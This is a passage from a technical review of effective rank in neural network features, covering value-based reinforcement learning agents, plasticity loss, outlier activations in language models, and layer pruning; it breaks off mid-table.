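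Their theory models each round of training as reproducing strong patterns in the targets almost fully and shrinking weak ones. Bootstrapping then carries the shrunken result into the next targets. If one round multiplies a direction by s, the sum over k rounds scales it by 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1). Two directions with s = 0.9 and s = 0.5 start out equal, reach 1.9 and 1.5 after two rounds, and approach 10 and 2 as k grows. The spectrum becomes less even, which lowers srank. In this example the ratio between the two directions levels off at 5, so the mechanism can explain a decline but not a complete collapse.

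A second analysis uses deep linear networks, in which large singular values outgrow small ones during each round. When the estimates are nearly correct, the new targets are almost copies of the network's own outputs, so they do little to restore lost directions. But this argument assumes that each round ends at a solution that trades accuracy for a lower srank, which is close to what it is meant to explain. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues later argued more broadly, in *Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Explicit Regularization* (2022), that the implicit regularisation credited with helping supervised networks could harm offline agents.

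### The link between rank and score in more settings

Gulcehre and colleagues examined whether low rank predicts poor scores in general. They again measured srank, this time in offline agents trained on small control problems, Atari games and a navigation task in DeepMind Lab. Their Atari runs lasted 2 million to 100 million gradient steps. One set of runs covered 12 learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and another covered 128 variations in settings such as activation function, data set size and additional losses.

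Agents with higher rank scored better when trained with a single algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a narrow range of learning rates. Across a broader range of settings, this correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed ranks matched the best scores from the narrow range, and some agents with high ranks scored poorly.

The link between srank and performance depended heavily on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, on two Atari games. The table gives the difference in average normalised score between agents with an srank above the median and those below it.

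| Game | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix (frequent rewards) | 0.09 | within 0.01 of zero |
| Gravitar (rare rewards) | 1.15 | 0.19 |

Another factor, such as the number of inactive units, could affect both rank and score, so even the large difference for ReLU on Gravitar does not estimate the effect of rank itself. Gulcehre and colleagues also measured how much individual settings change srank, starting from a ReLU network trained on all the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

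| Change | Effect on srank |
|---|---|
| tanh instead of ReLU | +67 ± 7 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | −54 ± 8 |
| Target network updated every 200 steps instead of 2,500 | −15 ± 8 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation added | −10 ± 8 |
| Self-supervised loss (CURL) added | +8 ± 8 |
| 5% of the data instead of all of it | +5 ± 8 |

A difference of 60 in srank between two agents may therefore come from their activation functions and reveal nothing about which plays better.

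Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, is another counterexample. With the usual settings, the network's rank did not collapse, yet DQN scored higher with a much lower rank. DQN also kept more of its score when the experimenters shifted or rescaled the images in six games. At high learning rates, the rank of the cloned agents collapsed too, so collapse does not require bootstrapping, although DQN's rank collapsed at lower learning rates.

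### Dead units and the phases of training

A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input is called dead. Dead units add nothing to the rank, so a layer's rank cannot exceed its number of live units. Gulcehre and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to more dead units in offline DQNs, and that the number of dead units at the end of training correlated strongly with srank.

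They describe three phases in the training of these agents. Srank first drops sharply within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. It then rises and levels off as the agent learns to score well. In some long runs it falls again, often to 1, and the score usually collapses with it. Dead units explain this last fall but not the early one, when few units are dead and the score does not drop.

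A low srank can therefore come from too little training or from a breakdown after too much. After 20 million steps, agents with very low learning rates had low ranks because they were still in the first phase, and those with high learning rates because they had reached the third. This makes rank an unreliable guide for choosing between agents. When Gulcehre and colleagues picked the learning rate with the highest srank, the average shortfall from the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 after 2 million steps and 0.40 after 20 million. When they picked the one with the fewest dead units, the shortfalls were 0.45 and 0.25.

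Low rank and failure coincided most clearly when every unit in the last hidden layer had died. The feature matrix then contains only zeros, so its exact rank is 0, although srank cannot go below 1. The network gives the same values for every state, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. In the small control problems, agents performed poorly once srank had reached 1 in this way.

Networks with tanh did not show this late collapse. On the DeepMind Lab task, a recurrent tanh network kept its rank, but the rank fell to a very small value when Gulcehre and colleagues switched the activation to ReLU.

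### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when earlier training makes it worse at learning new tasks. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to perform old tasks. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured plasticity loss directly by giving a trained network new targets and a fixed number of training steps, then recording the remaining error.

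They first trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with a sequence of 30 targets, each the output of a different random network. Errors were larger on later targets, especially in small networks. Networks with about a million parameters instead got better at fitting new targets, so a large surplus of parameters can protect against the problem. Agents trained on Atari also became modestly worse at fitting random targets in most games.

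Lyle and colleagues then divided the matrix of last-hidden-layer features by the square root of the number of states (5,000) and measured rank as the number of singular values above a fixed cut-off. Unlike srank, this count falls if all the features shrink towards zero together. Rank declined consistently only in games with rare rewards, whereas the ability to fit new targets also declined in games with frequent rewards. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) even reports cases in which rank rose while networks became worse at fitting structured targets.

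In games where Rainbow, an improved DQN, did not reach superhuman scores, agents with low ranks earned less than half the average human score. One agent playing a version of Pong with rarer rewards made progress only after its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficient rank appears necessary for learning but is not enough by itself, because an agent must also explore and assign credit to the right actions. The broad sweep by Gulcehre and colleagues suggests that the necessary rank can be quite low.

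Interest has since moved from feature rank to the curvature of the loss. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In their linearised model, gradient descent with step size η multiplies each component of the error by 1 − ηλ each step, where λ is the matching eigenvalue of a matrix closely related to the Hessian. After 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, about 0.1% of a component with eigenvalue 0.69 remains, compared with half of a component with eigenvalue 0.069. If most eigenvalues are tiny at the start of a new task, the network cannot learn it in the time available.

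In one approximation, the rank of a layer's curvature matrix is the rank of its incoming features times the rank of its error signals. For a 512 × 512 weight matrix, which has 262,144 weights, ten feature directions and ten error directions mean that the loss curves in at most 100 independent directions. With 200 feature directions and the same ten error directions, the limit is 2,000. Either low-rank features or low-rank error signals can therefore slow later learning.

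Prakash and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish one new pair of ImageNet classes after another, a benchmark from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues. The network's Hessian had many sizeable eigenvalues at the start of task 50 but only a few by task 300. This collapse preceded the failure to learn, and methods that preserved plasticity also kept the spectrum broad. Prakash and colleagues cite the *Nature* paper for a link between falling feature rank and loss of plasticity. They acknowledge that their claim about the cause of this loss rests on experiments, not a proof.

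### Enough directions for the present task

These findings are consistent with each other if rank is compared with what the task requires. A classifier with ten fixed classes can reduce its features to nine directions without losing anything needed for those classes. A DQN with one output per action can represent its current values with no more feature directions than actions, because the features could be the values themselves.

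The same features may be inadequate when the targets change. Suppose a game has four actions and an agent's features have settled into four directions that reproduce its current values. The agent then discovers a reward that depends on a key, but its features are identical with and without the key. Retraining the last layer cannot help, so the earlier layers have to make the features distinguish the two cases again. They can do this only if enough units are active and gradients still reach them.

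Learning fails outright when the rank is too low to fit even the current targets. States that should have different values then have nearly the same features, as in the gridworlds where the features could no longer fit the optimal values. No single srank value marks this point, because tasks need different numbers of directions and a weak direction may still be useful. Measuring the error in fitting current and new targets and counting dead units gives better evidence than the rank alone.

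### A criterion for collapsed runs

*Representations Have Trajectories* proposes a numerical criterion for total collapse, based on 4,084 models trained by supervised learning to fit synthetic linear maps from 32 examples and 306 trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. A run counts as collapsed if the stable rank of its lowest-ranked layer is at most 1.05 both at its minimum and at the end of training, and the final entropy rank, calculated from unsquared singular values, is at most 1.5. A stable rank of at most 1.05 means that one direction accounts for at least 95% of the sum of squared singular values.

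The second condition matters because one dominant direction can make the measured rank low even when many other directions are useful. The study's convolutional network, described earlier, reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its lowest-ranked layer ended with a stable rank of only 1.05, but the entropy rank stayed above 10 in every layer.

The synthetic runs fell into four groups. A run counts as recovered if its stable rank was 1.5 or lower at some point but ended above 1.5, with a rise of more than 0.1 from its minimum.

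| Course of the rank | Share of runs | Reached a training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Fell low and recovered | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| Stayed low without total collapse | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| Collapsed | 27.1% | 0.9% |

After adjustment for architecture, optimiser, activation function, depth and the rank of the task, recovered runs still had 4.6 times the odds of success of runs that always had a high rank. This does not show that recovery causes success, because the groups depend on the final rank, which successful learning may itself have raised. In an analysis that used only the first quarter of training, 35.8% of the runs that were already recovering succeeded, compared with 4.9% of those that were stuck, but this analysis did not adjust for differences in their settings.

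The word "collapse" is also misleading for most of these runs. In a larger set of 6,804 synthetic runs, all 2,846 collapsed networks already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 after one training step. They had failed to escape a poor starting point, whereas Kumar and colleagues' agents lost rank during training. Half of the 6,804 runs deliberately started from rank-one weights, and 54.4% of those collapsed, compared with 29.3% of the runs with ordinary initial weights. Among the original 4,084, skip connections reduced the proportion of runs that collapsed from 43.6% to 8.5%.

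On CIFAR-10, 41 of 192 convolutional networks without skip connections met the criterion, and all 41 performed at chance. The experimenters chose their thresholds using the same networks, so this is a consistency check and not an independent test. The 18 networks in this group whose stable rank stayed high, always above 1.5, also failed to learn, because their gradients had vanished.

### Whether restoring rank restores performance

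Kumar and colleagues tried to raise srank by adding to the training loss a penalty equal to the square of the features' largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. The penalty generally raised srank in offline training, but its effect on scores varied between agents. In the table, CQL is an offline method that guards against overestimating the value of actions missing from the data.

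| Agent | Training | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | offline, 5% of the data | +74.5% |
| CQL | offline, 5% of the data | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | online, many updates per step | +20.6% |
| DQN | online, many updates per step | −11.5% |

With the penalty, DQN improved in all 16 games in the offline test and CQL improved in 11. This is the strongest evidence that preventing rank collapse can help, but the penalty also limits the size of the features, which could explain part of the gain. Kumar and colleagues describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

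Gulcehre and colleagues found several ways to raise the rank without raising the score, such as replacing ReLU with tanh. A heavily weighted self-supervised loss prevented the collapse but made agents play worse, possibly because it forced them to represent irrelevant details of the images. In another experiment, the researchers froze a partly trained agent and trained a copy of it on the games the frozen agent played. When the copy learned from recorded total rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, its rank rose but its score still fell.

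Lyle and colleagues preserved rank with a different method, InFeR, which adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values. Across 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow's overall performance, with large gains in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but it slowed learning in games such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed the slowdown, which suggests that the extra outputs had been using units the network needed to learn the game.

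They also tested whether additional directions alone could explain InFeR's benefit. They attached the features of an untrained random network to those of Rainbow, which gave the last layer more directions. These agents performed about as well as ordinary Rainbow, so InFeR's benefit must come largely from its effect on how the earlier layers learn.

Prakash and colleagues separated the effects of rank and weight size. They trained networks on sequences of tasks in four environments: MNIST images with rearranged pixels, pairs of ImageNet classes, a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, and a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed. Rewarding high entropy rank in the features did not by itself prevent loss of plasticity in any of them. Weight decay alone preserved plasticity in all but the ImageNet pairs. The two together preserved it in all four, so a higher feature rank helped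 on the ImageNet pairs only when weight decay also kept the weights small.

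## Rank across the layers of language models

Many estimates of effective rank in language models fall to nearly 1 in the middle layers and rise again towards the output, and in most of the models measured so far, the late layers are not the low-rank ones. Much of the fall comes from a few tokens with extremely large activations, and the fall largely disappears when experimenters rescale those tokens or stop the activations from forming.

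### Why the number of classes sets no limit

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. Meta's open Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Neural collapse limits the rank to K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Here that limit is about 30 times the model's width, so it does not restrict the rank.

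Text also prevents the features of each class from shrinking to a point. Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma. The features for this opening are the same whichever token follows, so they cannot sit at a different point for each next token. Token frequencies are also very uneven, and language models rarely train long enough to reach the phase in which the features of image classifiers collapse.

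Parts of neural collapse still developed with scale. Across 30 architectures with widths from 64 to 1,024, larger models and longer training made the classes more compact relative to the distances between them and spread the class means more evenly over a sphere. If 29,233 class means were spread perfectly evenly in 1,024 dimensions, their participation ratio would be 1,024. Compact classes would therefore leave the rank close to the full width here, whereas they reduce the features of a ten-class image classifier to nine directions.

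### The residual stream and its outliers

Skip connections also carry earlier features forward. The attention and feed-forward layers of each transformer block add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which most studies of rank in language models measure. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the first and last layers turn the stream's vectors by nearly 90 degrees, but most middle layers turn them only slightly. Features added early therefore tend to persist.

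Among them are massive activations, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes as extreme values in a few units for a handful of tokens. The usual carrier is the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to lower the rank of a prompt's uncentred token matrix. Let M be the squared length of its vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. Then

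σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

so the leading direction's share of the squared singular values is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while each of the others has length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so the leading direction has at least 99.9% of the total. The entropy rank on squared singular values is at most 1.015, even if the other 999 vectors are all perpendicular to one another. On unsquared singular values, it would be about 63 in that case. The middle layer of Wang's Qwen3-0.6B showed the same contrast, with an entropy rank near 1 on covariance eigenvalues but a far higher RankMe. Wang points out that the first measure cannot be used to detect damage to the model, because it is already near its minimum.

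Centring barely reduces the outlier's effect, because the outlier is rare. If one token in 1,000 has an extreme vector, subtracting the mean removes only about a thousandth of the variance that token adds. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) used centred covariances from 100,000 tokens and still found participation ratios between 1.02 and 1.09 in the middle layers of three Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the variance rank at 99% was 1. Centring would remove the outlier if it contributed equally to every row, for example if each row averaged all the tokens in a prompt and the prompts had equal lengths.

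Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward layer's output only for the beginning-of-sequence token. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. (The paper quotes these values in bits but labels its plots as normalised entropy, so they do not convert reliably to a rank.) The attention sink also disappeared, meaning attention heads no longer gave this token most of their weight.

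*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to a single layer, after which they keep their direction. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations formed in more than one stage in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, and that the compression disappeared only when they removed every stage.

Massive activations may serve a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier formed again inside that channel. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, normalisation makes the features of tokens with massive activations nearly constant, so they work like additional parameters. An entropy rank near 1 therefore reflects something close to a built-in constant and gives almost no information about how many directions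 ordinary tokens use.

### Whether the late layers are the low-rank ones

*Layer by Layer* described the middle-layer valley before its cause was clear. It measured the entropy of the squared singular values of uncentred token representations, one prompt at a time. In Pythia-410M, this entropy fell in the middle layers and recovered later. It stayed high in BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each token, and changed less with depth in Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. *Layer by Layer* attributes the valley to training on next-token prediction. It also found that the layers' outputs were only mildly compressed and that the drop appeared when they were added to the residual stream, which is consistent with an outlier stored in the stream.

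Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell at the layers where the first token's vector grew. Across six models, the correlation between the two changes averaged −0.9. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the ratio of the first token's vector length to the other tokens' fell from more than 1,000 to less than 10, and the entropy recovered. The same fall and recovery appeared in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

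Measurements from 2026 consistently show the late rise. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the participation ratio and an entropy rank in eight models. In every model, both were close to their minimum in the middle layers and rose near the output. The early layers differed by family, with ranks high in Qwen but already near the minimum in Llama and Mistral. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), matrix entropy peaked around layer 27 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B also showed a far higher entropy rank in the last layer than in the middle one. In VGG-19, by contrast, rank falls and stays low to the end.

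Other measurements show no valley. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effective rank over 16 million tokens in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The rank rose through the early layers, peaked and then varied little. Model family cannot explain the disagreement, because other researchers found a participation ratio of 1.02 in the middle of a Qwen2.5 model. The treatment of outliers might explain it, because excluding the first token, rescaling the rows or using unsquared singular values would each make the valley much shallower.

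*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses each token position separately across 262,144 sentences, which keeps the first token apart from the rest. In Llama 3.2-1B, the binary codes that a trained autoencoder produced for a given position had higher entropy in deeper layers. This suggests that variety grows with depth, although this entropy cannot be converted to a rank.

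Within a block, the attention and feed-forward layers change the effective rank in opposite directions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the residual stream before and after each layer at the bottleneck of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). In theory, attention without skip connections makes tokens more alike, but the increase measured here shows that this result predicts little about complete models. Both changes are tiny compared with the almost 300-fold increase Wang obtained by rescaling the tokens.

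The valley's position also does not reliably indicate which layer is most useful. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes for classification worked best between 25% and 75% of the depth, where compression was strongest, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. However, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), features separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise.

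### How much of the feed-forward width is used

A feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from the model's width d to a larger number of hidden units, applies an activation function and projects the result back to d. These layers can hold two thirds of a language model's parameters, so unused directions in them could waste many parameters.

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, varying the hidden width from d to 8d. They calculated ranks from the centred covariance of the hidden units after activation. Outliers in the residual stream need not dominate this covariance, because they are normalised before they enter the layer.

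| Model | Hidden units | Participation ratio | Entropy rank, eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 (d) | 11 | 112 |
| 70M | 2,048 (4d) | 13 | 338 |
| 70M | 4,096 (8d) | 46 | 975 |
| 130M | 768 (d) | 14 | 135 |
| 130M | 3,072 (4d) | 25 | 582 |
| 130M | 6,144 (8d) | 53 | 1,257 |
| 250M | 768 (d) | 20 | 221 |
| 250M | 3,072 (4d) | 29 | 717 |
| 250M | 6,144 (8d) | 80 | 1,777 |

In the 250M model, the entropy rank was about 29% of the width at widths of both d and 8d, while the participation ratio fell from 2.6% to 1.3%. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance and that the dominant directions saturate early.

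The evidence for saturation is weak. The fitted power laws have rank growing as width raised to an exponent. For the entropy rank, the exponents were 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 in order of model size. For the participation ratio, they were 0.45 ± 0.78, 0.60 ± 0.41 and 0.41 ± 0.67. All three intervals include 1, so these fits do not rule out rank growing in proportion to width. The participation ratio also varied erratically in the 250M model: it was 65 at 2d, 23 at 6d and 80 at 8d.

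Added units can be useful even when only a small share of directions is dominant. Widening the feed-forward layers of a GPT-2 model from d to 2.67d lowered its perplexity from 15.63 to 14.07, although the participation ratio stayed at around 1% of the width. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. The wider model has more parameters in total, but the result shows that the added parameters contributed to its performance.

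Perplexity rose much more when the spectrum truly collapsed. In a 250M model that normalised the residual stream after each layer's addition, perplexity was 27.1 with a feed-forward hidden width of d but 1,428 with a width of 2.67d. At the larger width, nearly all the variance fell into one or two directions. When Jha and Reagen also normalised the feed-forward weights, the spectrum stayed broad and perplexity at 2.67d was 25.1. The failed runs were unstable, so the collapse may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

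### The output layer as a bottleneck

A language model's output can have too low a rank to match the true distribution of language, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. The final features have width d, and one weight matrix turns them into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix of logits over all contexts therefore has rank at most d. Subtracting the softmax normaliser turns logits into log-probabilities and raises the rank by at most one. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has a rank higher than d + 1, the model cannot reproduce it exactly, however good its earlier layers are.

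A classifier needs only two directions to give the correct class the highest logit, however many classes there are, as the circle arrangement showed. A language model has a harder task because it must also assign suitable probabilities to many plausible next tokens.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, estimated how many dimensions a language model's output matrix needs. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance declined noticeably below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. They also built a matrix of next-token probabilities from counts of five-token sequences and measured how well lower-rank matrices approximated it. Halving the approximation error took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. The language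 models performed acceptably with far fewer dimensions than that, so the probability matrix overstates how many they need in practice.

The bottleneck may explain why some small models get worse late in training. In the Pythia family, models with up to 410 million parameters reached their lowest loss and then got worse. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the end of training. In the smallest models, the singular values of the output matrix became steadily more even, as if training were using every available direction, and then one suddenly became much larger than the rest.

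At about the same time, the last-layer features in models with 160 million parameters or fewer came to point in similar directions, with a high average cosine similarity. Larger Pythia models did not show this in the last layer. Cosine similarity does not measure rank, and a large shared mean can raise it without removing any variation. But these results reverse the usual link between low rank and overparameterisation, since the degenerate features appeared in the models with the least capacity. Godey and colleagues show that the changes coincide, but not that the bottleneck caused the decline.

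### Rank during pretraining and fine-tuning

The rank of the last layer can fall, rise and fall again while the loss steadily improves. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo 2 and Pythia models through pretraining. It took the last token's features from 15,000 text sequences and calculated the entropy rank of their covariance eigenvalues. The paper calls this measure RankMe, although the original RankMe uses singular values. Using only last tokens keeps the outlier at the start of each sequence out of the matrix.

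The rank dropped rapidly during the warm-up, when the learning rate was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold and later declined. In OLMo 2 7B, it rose and fell again late in training. As the rank grew, the Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data increasingly closely. Most of the improvement in answering factual questions came during the later decline. These are correlations over time, and many other things change during training.

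A simple linear model reproduced the three phases. Training first separated the most frequent classes, and the features then expanded as predictions for those classes grew more confident. Rare classes separated last and reused the strongest directions, so variance became more concentrated. The final decline occurred only when some classes were much more common than others and the number of classes exceeded the width. Language modelling meets both conditions, while CIFAR-10 meets neither.

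The middle-layer valley develops differently. *Layer by Layer* found that the entropy within prompts fell steadily in the middle of Pythia-410M during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley began at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when massive activations emerged. This is compatible with the earlier history because the valley reflects variation between the tokens of a single prompt, including the outlier, while the earlier history reflects variation between the last tokens of different texts.

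Li and colleagues also tested whether the leading principal directions of the features were the useful ones, by either removing them or keeping only them. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
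| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Removing the 50 strongest directions had almost no effect, while keeping only those 50 left the models performing little better than chance. An estimator that counts only the dominant directions would therefore leave out nearly everything this task depends on.

Fine-tuning raised or lowered the rank depending on the method. Li and colleagues measured checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained in three stages. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The final model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts, but fewer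 when each had 256. The lower rank thus accompanied a narrower range of solutions. *Layer by Layer* found a higher entropy within prompts in Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical training and fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, than in the ordinary Qwen2.5. Reasoning training does not always lower the rank, though the two studies used different measures.

### Rank and model size

The Pythia models are the best available test of size at fixed data, because they all trained on the same text in the same order. *Layer by Layer* compared models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found a deeper middle-layer valley in the larger ones. Its matrices include the first token, which is an outlier, so this may mean only that the first token grows relative to the others. Godey and colleagues found the opposite trend at the output, where only the small models had highly aligned features,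 so larger models look less compressed there.

Li and colleagues observed the same phases of pretraining in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. This shows that training follows a similar course across these sizes, but not how the final rank changes with size. Jha and Reagen's 130M and 250M models have feed-forward layers of the same width. At a width of 4d, the larger model had a higher participation ratio (29 against 25) and a higher entropy rank (717 against 582). At 2.67d, it had a lower participation ratio (26 against 32) and a lower entropy rank (514 against 525). These comparisons do not support a general rule that adding parameters at fixed data lowers or raises the rank.

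## Whether low-rank layers can be removed

A layer with low-rank inputs can usually be stored with far fewer weights. But low rank is poor evidence that the whole layer can be removed, because the network may still depend on what the layer computes.

### Three kinds of waste

A network has unused width if its layers could have fewer units, unneeded depth if it could have fewer layers, and unneeded parameters if it could keep its width and depth but use fewer weights. These can occur separately, so a network may need all its layers even though each weight matrix is larger than necessary, or have too many layers even though none of them could be narrower.

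### Replacing one weight matrix with two

Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a 512 × 512 matrix W, and all the inputs lie in r directions. Let V be the 512 × r matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions. Then h = VVᵀh for every input, so

Wh = (WV)(Vᵀh).

The two factors, WV and Vᵀ, together have 1,024r weights. With r = 10, that is 10,240 weights, or 3.9% of the original 262,144. At r = 256, there is no saving. If the inputs lie in r directions only after their mean is subtracted, adjusting the layer's bias compensates for the mean.

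If the inputs have rank exactly r, the replacement is exact for those inputs, even if W has full rank. A new image whose features lie partly outside the span of those inputs would lose that part.

With real features, r is an effective rank, and discarding the remaining directions causes an error. The mean squared error in the output is the sum of λᵢ‖Wvᵢ‖² over the discarded directions, where vᵢ is the ith principal direction of the centred inputs and λᵢ is the variance along it. In the idealised late layer described earlier, keeping nine directions discards 2.7% of the input variance. The output also loses 2.7% of its variance if W stretches every direction equally, but it loses 74% if W stretches the discarded directions ten times as much as the kept ones. Keeping the leading principal directions of the outputs Wh instead avoids this problem and uses the same number of weights. Later layers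 may still amplify or suppress the remaining error.

Low rank after the activation function can also show that a layer has more units than it needs. If the outputs of 512 ReLU units have an exact rank of 10, there are ten units whose weighted sums reproduce all the others. In the three-unit table at the start, unit 3 equals the sum of units 1 and 2, so an engineer can delete it and add its outgoing weights to those of units 1 and 2. If the neighbouring layers also have 512 units, cutting the layer to ten units reduces the matrices before and after it from 524,288 weights in total to 10,240. When the rank is only approximately ten, the best ten units usually reproduce the layer's outputs less accurately than ten principal directions would.

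Low rank before the activation function does not allow this. In the earlier example of 100 ReLU units with different offsets, the centred outputs have rank 1 before ReLU but can have rank 100 after it, so deleting a unit can remove a direction from the layer's output.

### A factorised vision transformer

*Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (Zerihun, 2025) tested for unneeded parameters in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 768 numbers per token. After fine-tuning the model on CIFAR-100, Zerihun replaced every weight matrix in its attention and feed-forward layers with two factors of rank r, then trained the factorised network to match the original's logits and the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers. Zerihun repeated this for 16 values of r between 2 and 256.

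The factorised network reached between 85% and 95% of the original's accuracy at ranks from about 16 to 34. At rank 32 it had about one eleventh of the original's parameters and classified 69.46% of the images correctly, compared with 73.35% for the original, so it made 15% more errors. The experiment used only one random seed. The factorised network's accuracy also varied from 56.91% to 69.57% depending on the training loss, so a shortfall at a given rank may come from training rather than from too few directions.

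Zerihun calls the range from 16 to 34 the network's effective rank, but it describes the weight matrices rather than the features. Each block adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the feed-forward layer. If each output has a rank of 32, the 24 outputs together can span all 768 directions. The experiment is therefore evidence that some parameters are unneeded, but not that some of the width is unused.

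### Shortened and reset networks

Masarczyk and colleagues tested for unneeded depth by training versions of VGG-19 with different numbers of convolutional layers. Each network learned two tasks in turn, each with five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The shorter networks were about as accurate as the full one until they had fewer layers than its extractor. This suggests the tunnel's depth was unnecessary for these tasks, although telling five classes apart is easier than telling ten.

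This is compatible with the finding that resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values damaged a trained VGG-19. The shorter networks could learn a new classifier, whereas the reset network had to use its old one. Suppose the extractor outputs a positive number for cats and a negative number for dogs, and a middle layer reverses the sign before the classifier. The classifier then learns that negative means cat. If the middle layer's weights are replaced with random ones, the numbers reaching the classifier no longer have this meaning. A network trained without the middle layer learns that positive means cat.

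A trained tunnel can work with a different extractor. Masarczyk and colleagues saved the extractor and tunnel of a VGG-19 after it learned each of two five-class tasks in turn. On the first task, the first extractor scored 92.04% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the later one. On the second task, the second extractor scored 93.94% with its own tunnel and 93.72% with the earlier one. The tunnels were not independent, because the later one started from the earlier one's weights and tunnel weights change little during training. When the second task had fewer classes than the first, one of the two swaps failed. The later tunnel performed poorly on the first task, as would be expected if it had kept too few directions.

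### Cutting layers during training

Sciandra and colleagues used the tunnel to shrink classifiers. Their method relies on the split described earlier, in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance rises in early layers and falls in late ones. Once no layer had switched between these patterns for 15 epochs, they replaced the late layers with a single linear layer and continued training.

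This removed between 35.2% and 94.2% of the parameters, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The table shows some results, averaged over five runs. CUB is a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Network | Data set | Parameters removed | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, shortened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
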